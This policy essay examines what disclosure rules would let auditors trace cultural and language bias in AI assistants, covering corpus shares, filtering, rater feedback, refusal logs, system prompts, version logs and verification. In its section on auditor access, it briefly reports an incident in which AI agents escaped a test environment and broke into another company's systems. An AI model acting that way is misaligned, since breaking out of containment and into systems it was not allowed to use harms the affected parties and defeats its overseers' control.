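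In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget turned this into contract guidance in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask about post-training, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Some of this would greatly help an outside auditor, but the vendor gives it to the agency. A member of the public could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act lets agencies withhold confidential business information.

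The order's reference standard is also very different from those in a cultural audit. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers must keep out of their models, but it has no test for favouring one country's customs over another's. An assistant that gave users in Spain the American emergency number could satisfy the order's two principles on ideology, and its answer would count only as a factual error. The government may also buy a version with a different system prompt from the consumer product's, and the documents for that version wouldn't fully describe what the teacher in Nairobi uses.

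### China's tests for refusals

China has had detailed rules on refusals since 2024. Companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document, TC260-003, published in February 2024, sets out what to test. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 document.

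Before training, a company must check its corpus for 31 listed risks, including threats to state power and discrimination by ethnicity, nationality or region. Reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. This check can remove abusive text about a nationality, but it doesn't measure whether the corpus contains enough text by people from that country.

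The company also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more. The second contains questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, culture, customs, ethnic groups and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample.

The second bank is a good idea for any audit of refusals, because it penalises a model for being too cautious. The overall limit can still hide a bias. Suppose 12 of the 300 sampled questions are about ethnic groups, and the model refuses all 12 but answers everything else. Its refusal rate is 4%, so it passes. A company can also fill the bank with easy questions. That may be one reason Pan and Xu found high refusal rates in some Chinese models, though most of those models predate the 2024 document.

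Companies submit their results to the authorities, who publish lists of registered services but not the question banks or refusal rates. An outside auditor therefore learns only that a service has passed.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. Detailed rules for applications took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

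The Act can cover an AI assistant that is part of a designated service, such as the AI summaries in Google Search or Grok on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, which shows that it considers built-in AI features to be covered. An auditor could ask X for Grok's refusal counts by language, for example. X could object that the request would expose trade secrets, and the regulator would decide.

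Standalone chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The right to request data depends on designation, which might cover only the search feature, so auditors should check the Commission's current list before planning a study that relies on this right.

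The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on fundamental rights and public debate. An audit of how an assistant teaches colonial history to European pupils might qualify, but a study of the answers it gives in Nairobi would need to show why those answers matter in Europe.

### US state and city laws on audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a short report with each new model, listing its intended uses and the languages it supports. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor, and cultural bias is outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The list of supported languages is still useful, because an auditor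 can test whether the model works equally well in all of them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also concerns severe harms.

New York City has the best-known American law that requires a bias audit. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated tools to choose between job applicants have needed an independent audit from within the past year. They must publish the rates at which the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. This shows that a government can require published test results without making a company reveal its training data. But the law applies only to hiring and promotion, and its categories would miss bias based on caste or nationality.

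The table shows what each of these regimes provides towards the three documents that auditors lack.

| Regime | Model card | Training-corpus statistics | Refusal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | A link, if the developer has published a card | Descriptions and size bands for the public, with no share for each language | Nothing |
| EU technical file | Much of the content, for regulators only | Sources, filtering and amounts, for regulators only | No specific requirement |
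| California's AB 2013 | Nothing | A general description for the public | Nothing |
| US federal purchasing rules | A model, system or data card, for the agency | Possibly some, for the agency | Possibly a description of filters, for the agency |
| China's standard | Nothing for the public | Results of content checks, for regulators only | Refusal rates on test questions, for regulators only |
| Digital Services Act | Possibly internal test results, for approved researchers | Possibly, if relevant to a risk in the EU | Possibly, for assistants within designated services |
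| California's SB 53 | Intended uses and supported languages, for the public | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York City's hiring law | Published bias results for one kind of tool | Nothing | Nothing |

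## What a disclosure rule would need to require

A disclosure rule would help auditors most if it required companies to release the records auditors need to answer questions that external tests leave open. Requiring companies to release every document they have would be less useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* gives the example of American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers.

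### Who should see each record

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. A school choosing an AI assistant needs a few reliable figures. A researcher looking for the cause of a bias needs much more detail, and a regulator checking the figures needs the data behind them. The table divides seven records among these audiences.

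| Record | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus shares | Share of each language and region, before and after filtering | Counts that combine language, region and source type, and a list of websites | Random samples of kept and discarded text |
| Filtering rules | A description, and how much of each language the filters kept | The filters themselves, to run on test pages | Internal experiments and records of decisions |
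| Post-training feedback | Number of judgements by country and language, and the instructions | Samples of rated answers | Contracts, and interviews with the people who gave feedback |
| Refusals | The policy, and refusal rates with small numbers hidden | The full table, on a secure computer | The program that counts refusals, and samples to check it |
| System prompts | The text, apart from security-sensitive passages | The complete text | The complete text |
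| Version log | Every change and its date | Access to old versions | Engineering records |
| Bias evaluations | Results and most of the prompts | The remaining prompts and all the answers | A list of every test the company ran |

Current AI laws mostly lack any provision for vetted researchers. They are worth including because, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out, nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system. Company staff know its internals best, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. A Kenyan historian, for example, might notice an omission that a regulator in Brussels would not look for.

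Access may be of little use if the company sets the terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A disclosure rule should let the regulator set the scope and decide on redactions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) warns that developers may otherwise avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar criticism of the AI Act's confidentiality article and calls for regulators to have access on confidential but enforceable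 terms.

Researchers also need to test the product. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups, and measured how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap. Extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes reported a model's response to a different input, and internal access was decisive. These classifiers were far simpler than a chat assistant, but the results suggest that a rule should give vetted researchers a generous query allowance as well as documents.

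### Corpus shares before and after filtering

An outside auditor can't tell whether a developer never collected certain pages or collected them and threw them away. To settle this, the developer would have to publish a table of token counts after each stage of filtering, in a format that a computer can read. This is an invented record for Swahili:

| Stage | All text (billion tokens) | Swahili (billion tokens) | Swahili share |
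|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 15,000 | 60 | 0.40% |
| After removing duplicates | 12,000 | 48 | 0.40% |
| After removing illegal and harmful content | 11,500 | 46 | 0.40% |
| After the quality filter | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% |

The developer kept 10/60 = 16.7% of the Swahili text and 10,000/15,000 = 66.7% of all text, so it kept Swahili at a quarter of the overall rate (16.7/66.7 = 0.25). It had six times as much Swahili as it used, and the whole fall in Swahili's share happened at the quality filter. Someone who saw only the final share might conclude that the web has little Swahili.

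A low rate doesn't prove that the filter was unfair, because much of the discarded text might have been spam or poor machine translation. To find out, a regulator could draw 400 random pages from the 36 billion Swahili tokens that the quality filter removed and ask Swahili readers which pages were worth keeping. Suppose they chose 300, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the pages were of similar length, the filter would have removed about 27 billion tokens of good Swahili, nearly three times as much as it kept.

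The table should also have a row for the tokens used in training, counting repeats, since a developer can train a model on the same text several times. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that developers can offset gaps in a dataset by giving some of the data more weight, and that no current rule covers weighting done through the design of the training algorithm.

Figures for each language's share of the data would not by themselves reveal Kenyan scholarship in English, so researchers need counts that combine language, region and type of source, such as English-language newspapers from Kenya. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* proposes a similar minimum standard of information about which sources went into which dataset.

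#### Records that don't exist

A developer may not know where a text comes from. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raises this kind of objection in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026). Mullin argues that AB 412, a California bill on copyrighted works in training data, demands information that often doesn't exist. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and a story on a message forum may carry no sign of who owns it.

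The objection applies equally to an author's country, because forum posts rarely include it, but less to language, which software can usually identify from the text. A workable rule would require developers to report the publisher's country where they can determine it, describe their method, and include a row for "unknown". If 70% of the English text fell into that row, auditors would know that they could conclude little about Kenya.

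Developers may also not have counted what they discarded when training their existing models. The rule could require these counts only for future models and let companies write "not recorded" for older ones. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that companies say explicitly when they have no information, because readers can't tell what an empty field means.

A right to ask about individual works may be more practical than a complete list. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), the June version of the bill would have given developers 30 days to search their records for a rights owner's works and reply. That version mainly covered works registered with the US Copyright Office, which probably excludes most Kenyan schoolbooks. The bill stalled in committee in August, according to CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026). A bias rule could give vetted researchers a similar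 right to ask about any named source.

#### Trade secrets

Detailed figures could also reveal trade secrets, which is the objection behind xAI's lawsuit in California. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why a law more demanding than California's would be at greater risk in court. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, which the government may not take for public use without compensation. An appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas.

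Musser suggests having companies submit sensitive information to the government without a promise of permanent secrecy, and giving them a way to claim compensation without filing a federal lawsuit. The Massachusetts law had no such procedure. Legal scholars disagree about whether withholding the promise of secrecy would be enough.

Another objection to detailed disclosure is Google's worry that outsiders might plant harmful material in its data sources. An attacker or competitor would gain little from knowing that 0.10% of a corpus is Swahili, but far more from a full list of websites or the exact mix of code, books and mathematics. It therefore makes sense to publish each language's share of the corpus and show the rest only to vetted researchers and regulators.

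#### Checking the shares

If the developer names the Common Crawl release it used, and a vetted researcher can run the quality filter, the researcher can check whether the filter keeps about as much of that release's Swahili pages as the developer reported. Estimates from a tokenizer are too rough to confirm a share of 0.10%. A regulator with access to the corpus could confirm that figure to within 0.02 percentage points from about 96,000 random passages, which language-detection software could sort quickly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* concludes that judging whether data is representative takes either a large random sample or the whole dataset.

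### Filtering rules and the reasons for them

The Swahili record shows which filter removed the text, but not why the developer chose that filter. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing a dataset's composition without this rationale gives little accountability. Knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why that material is there or how anyone could contest it. Developers improvise many decisions about a dataset and change them as they go. Documentation written afterwards presents those decisions as a tidy sequence, which hides that the developer could have chosen differently. Orr therefore expects that even much more detailed figures on composition might not make companies accountable.

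Orr's main example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set the order in which their crawlers fetch pages. Research on other crawlers shows that this order can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. So the 60 billion tokens of Swahili "collected" in the invented record already depend on the crawler's priorities, which a complete account would include.

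Orr is right that numbers can't show whether a decision was justified. A filter that removed machine-translated spam could produce the same table as one that penalised any text unlike an English encyclopedia. But without the table, nobody would know that Swahili had fared worse than other languages or which filter to ask about. Reasons are also the easiest part of a disclosure to write in a way that makes the developer look good.

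*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) describes a company selling AI to public bodies that, when asked about its training data, replied that it had used "proprietary methods" and exceeded "industry best-practice standards". This answer gets the lowest score on a three-point scale. The documentation for a large Mistral model quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* is about as general as OpenAI's statement for California.

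The rule should require records from the time of the decision, which would make it less likely that companies invent reasons later. For a quality filter, these would include the examples of good and bad pages used to train it, its error rate in each language, the alternatives the team tested, and who made the final choice and when. A regulator could compare these records with the company's internal experiments. Vetted researchers could run Kenyan newspaper articles through the filter and see how many it rejects. Releasing the filter publicly would let spammers design pages to pass it.

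In the United States, a rule that requires developers to explain themselves may also face a First Amendment challenge. LawAI warns that how a transparency law is drafted matters more than many policymakers assume. Courts would probably accept a duty to hand over existing records and factual counts more readily than a duty to publish a justification.

### Who gave feedback in post-training

An auditor with access to versions of a model from before and after post-training may be able to show that a bias appeared in post-training, but not whether it came from the raters who compared answers or from their instructions. If an assistant avoids describing torture, for example, the raters may have disliked such descriptions or been instructed to mark down all violent detail. The developer might recruit different raters in the first case, but would have to rewrite the instructions in the second.

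The rule should require companies to disclose their full instructions to raters, including translations, and a table counting judgements by the rater's country, the language and the type of task. Counting raters instead could mislead. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites reports that Kenyan workers have labelled traumatic material for large AI companies. A company could present these workers as evidence of Kenyan influence on its model, even if none of them had judged an answer about Kenya.

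For judgements made by AI models, the company should disclose their share of the total, the name of the judging model and the written principles it applied. If one American-leaning model supplied most of the judgements in Swahili, an auditor would have a plausible cause of bias to investigate.

Outsiders can't check any of this by questioning the assistant. The best evidence would come from the raters and the firms that employ them, so the rule should let them speak to regulators without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Combining the figures for countries that have only a few raters would protect those raters' privacy.

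### Refusal policies and refusal rates

With test prompts, an auditor can estimate how often an assistant refuses certain questions, but not how often users ask them. A quarterly table of requests and refusals would provide the missing weights. The policy should accompany it, so that readers can see which refusals the company intended. This is an invented extract for users in Kenya:

| Language | Topic | Requests | Refused by the model | Blocked by a filter | Refusal rate |
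|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Colonial history | 60,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 3.0% |
| English | Same-sex relationships | 25,000 | 800 | 200 | 4.0% |
| Swahili | Colonial history | 5,000 | 90 | 360 | 9.0% |
| Swahili | Same-sex relationships | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 6.0% |
| Kikuyu | Colonial history | 400 | 12 | 48 | 15.0% |
| Kikuyu | Same-sex relationships | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Swahili speakers who ask about colonial history are refused three times as often as English speakers. The difference comes from the filter, which blocks 7.2% of these requests in Swahili and 0.5% in English. The model refuses 1.8% in Swahili and 2.5% in English. The auditor should therefore ask how the company tested the filter in Swahili. A fuller table would also group the refusals by the rule that the model or filter applied, such as the one on violent content.

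#### Hiding small numbers

The provider in this example hides any row with fewer than 100 requests or 10 refusals, including the Kikuyu row, which has 30 requests and 4 refusals. So few people may use the assistant in Kikuyu that someone who knows one of them could guess who had asked.

Hiding the row isn't enough if the provider publishes exact totals. Suppose it reports that Kikuyu speakers made 430 requests on the two topics and received 64 refusals. Anyone can subtract the 400 requests and 60 refusals in the visible row to recover the hidden 30 requests and 4 refusals. Exact totals for each topic would reveal them too. The provider could instead round all totals to the nearest hundred, which gives 400 requests and 100 refusals for Kikuyu. Subtraction then produces 0 requests and 40 refusals, which doesn't reveal the hidden numbers.

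This protection mainly disadvantages speakers of small languages, because their rows are the most likely to be hidden. Combining four quarters would help. At the same pace, the hidden row would reach 120 requests and 16 refusals in a year, enough to publish a refusal rate of 13.3%. The margin of error would be wide, from about 8% to 21%, but still entirely above the 6.0% for Swahili. Vetted researchers could work with the unrounded table on a secure computer and take away only results that a reviewer had checked for privacy.

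The rule shouldn't require providers to keep conversations longer than they do now. Their software can classify each request, add it to the count for its category, and delete the text on the normal schedule.

#### Checking the refusal rates

A company could make its rates look better by choosing convenient topics or by not counting deflections. The regulator should therefore set the list of topics and define what counts as a refusal. It should also require the company to report the classifier's error rate in each language, based on a sample coded by speakers of that language. Even if a company reported its rates honestly, the table would leave out silent omissions, because the classifier would record them as answers.

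Outsiders could partly check the counts by adding to them. An auditor might send 200 harmless questions in Kikuyu on a rare topic, spread over a quarter and several accounts, and see whether the next report shows roughly 200 more requests than usual. This would work best in rows that normally change little. The auditor would have to give the regulator a sealed copy of the plan beforehand.

### System prompts and a log of versions

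An auditor who finds a bias in a consumer product can't easily separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions. The rule should require providers to disclose the full system prompt for each product, country and language, along with any text they add only in certain situations. Brundage and colleagues include system prompts among the material that companies could give auditors.

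Publishing all safety instructions could help people get around them. A provider could withhold such passages from the public as long as it marked their location and length, so that readers would know something was missing.

A vetted researcher can check a disclosed prompt by submitting it through the developer interface and comparing the answers with those from the consumer product. If the answers still differ, the cause may be a filter, web search, a different model or an incomplete prompt. The researcher can ask the regulator to find out which.

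The version log should have one line for each change, with the date and time, the products and countries affected, the share of users, and the part of the system that changed. One line might be "3 March, 14:00 UTC, Kenya, mobile app, 10% of users, output filter updated". Without the share of users, an auditor might mistake a trial on one user in ten for random variation. Every answer should carry a version number that matches a line in the log.

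Outsiders can check the log of model changes more easily than any of the other records. Existing tests can detect changes in a model behind an interface without the provider's help. If a test detects a change on a day with no log entry, the auditor has good grounds to ask the provider about it. Researchers should also be able to use each major version for at least a year after it is replaced, since otherwise nobody can repeat an audit.

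### Bias evaluations with full prompts

A company that reports a cultural bias score for its model should also publish the prompts, the system settings, the scoring instructions and the model's answers. Wording and format can change the result, so a score is of little use without this information. The company should also list every bias test it ran on the model, because otherwise it could publish only the favorable results.

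Developers can train models to do well on published questions. A company could release 800 of its 1,000 prompts and give the other 200 to vetted researchers. If the next model improved greatly on the public prompts but not on the others, the researchers would suspect that it had been trained on the public ones. The researchers would need to choose the 200 at random so that the two sets were equally difficult.

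Brundage and colleagues also list user complaints and letters from outside researchers as possible evidence for auditors. Complaints would show which biases a company already knew about and whether its own tests covered them.

Musser suggests that regulators could sometimes set numerical performance standards instead of requiring disclosure, and thinks companies might prefer this. A standard could work for facts. For example, a regulator could limit how much less accurate an assistant may be about Kenya's government services than about Britain's. Setting a standard for values or contested history would be much harder because people disagree about the right answer.

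### Developers with few staff

Compiling these records takes time and money. *AI Model Facts*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that disclosure rules burden small companies most, since they lack large legal teams and face penalties for mistakes. The firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in lighter rules for them, but Mullin of the EFF makes much the same argument for non-profit and open-source projects.

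Some of these records take much more work to produce than others. A system prompt already exists as text, and a version log could be short for a product that rarely changes. Refusal statistics take more work because someone has to check the classifier in every language. A rule could require them only for products with, say, at least a million monthly users. Companies that adapt another firm's model could report only their own changes. A developer that releases its whole corpus shouldn't also have to count every region, since researchers can do that themselves. The June version of AB 412 had a comparable exemption for models trained only on freely available datasets.

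Exempting small developers completely would be a mistake, because a model with few users may be the main assistant for speakers of one language. SpeakLeash's notes on its Polish model suggest that a small team can provide at least some of this information. The regulator could reduce small developers' fear of penalties by letting them correct honest mistakes within 30 days.

### Verifying what companies disclose

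Regulators can inspect data and logs that companies would never publish, but only if they have the staff. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* uses American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. These agencies employ many food scientists, whereas few government agencies have AI experts.

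Inspection also needs penalties that companies take seriously. The California law that would probably be used to enforce AB 2013 caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A developer might rather pay that than disclose facts that could help copyright owners sue it. The same paper recommends giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money to do the job, and setting penalties in proportion to the harm.

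Independent auditors could help check bias disclosures. In autumn 2026 California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to adopt a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Lawmakers would need to add bias disclosures to the framework. But an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies and repeating a random sample of their checks.

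Cryptography offers some assurance about secret records without revealing them. A company can publish a commitment, a short code calculated from a file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. A company could commit to its corpus table, filters and rater instructions on the day it releases a model, at almost no cost. An inspector who examined the records two years later could confirm that nobody had changed them since the release, but the code wouldn't show whether they were true when the company committed to them.

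More advanced methods use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about a file without revealing the file. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. An auditor could choose passages from Kenyan and British newspapers and get a trustworthy score for each set without seeing the weights.

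Producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, counting only the operations the team's method covered, and checking it took less than half a second. Proofs for the largest commercial models would presumably take much longer. The proof also wouldn't show whether the consumer product uses the committed model, or whether Kenyan newspapers were in the corpus, since a model can predict a text well without having seen it. Liang and colleagues consider proving the whole training process prohibitively expensive for models of this type.

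*ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer to addressing training data by linking a model's response to a claimed training dataset while keeping both the dataset and the weights private. But a regulator would still have to examine the dataset to learn whether its Swahili pages were readable or how much the developer had discarded before creating it.

For most of the seven records, the best combination would be a commitment on release day followed by inspections of random samples. The commitment stops a company from preparing a better version before an inspection, and the inspections test whether the original was accurate.

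### Support and opposition

General descriptions of training data have the widest support. Both California and the EU already require them, and Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, calls transparency the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation. But much of the pressure comes from copyright owners. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored AB 412, while technology industry associations opposed it. In August 2026 the UK government responded to a petition on copyright, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, by promising to look at best practice on disclosing training content. A law written for copyright owners might require developers to list thousands of books without requiring them to disclose anything about filtering or refusals.

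The amount of detail is much more contested. Open Future, a European think tank, asked for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the EU settled for broad ranges. Companies will probably most strongly resist disclosing exact shares and lists of websites, because they regard them as trade secrets.

No established law requires developers to disclose refusal rates by language, and no court case has challenged such a requirement. Social media provides a precedent, since large platforms regularly report how much content they remove and why, as EU law requires. Disclosing system prompts would be less new, because US agencies can already ask about them when they buy a model. A version log may be the easiest requirement to introduce first, because it contains no training data or user conversations and outsiders can start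 checking it immediately.
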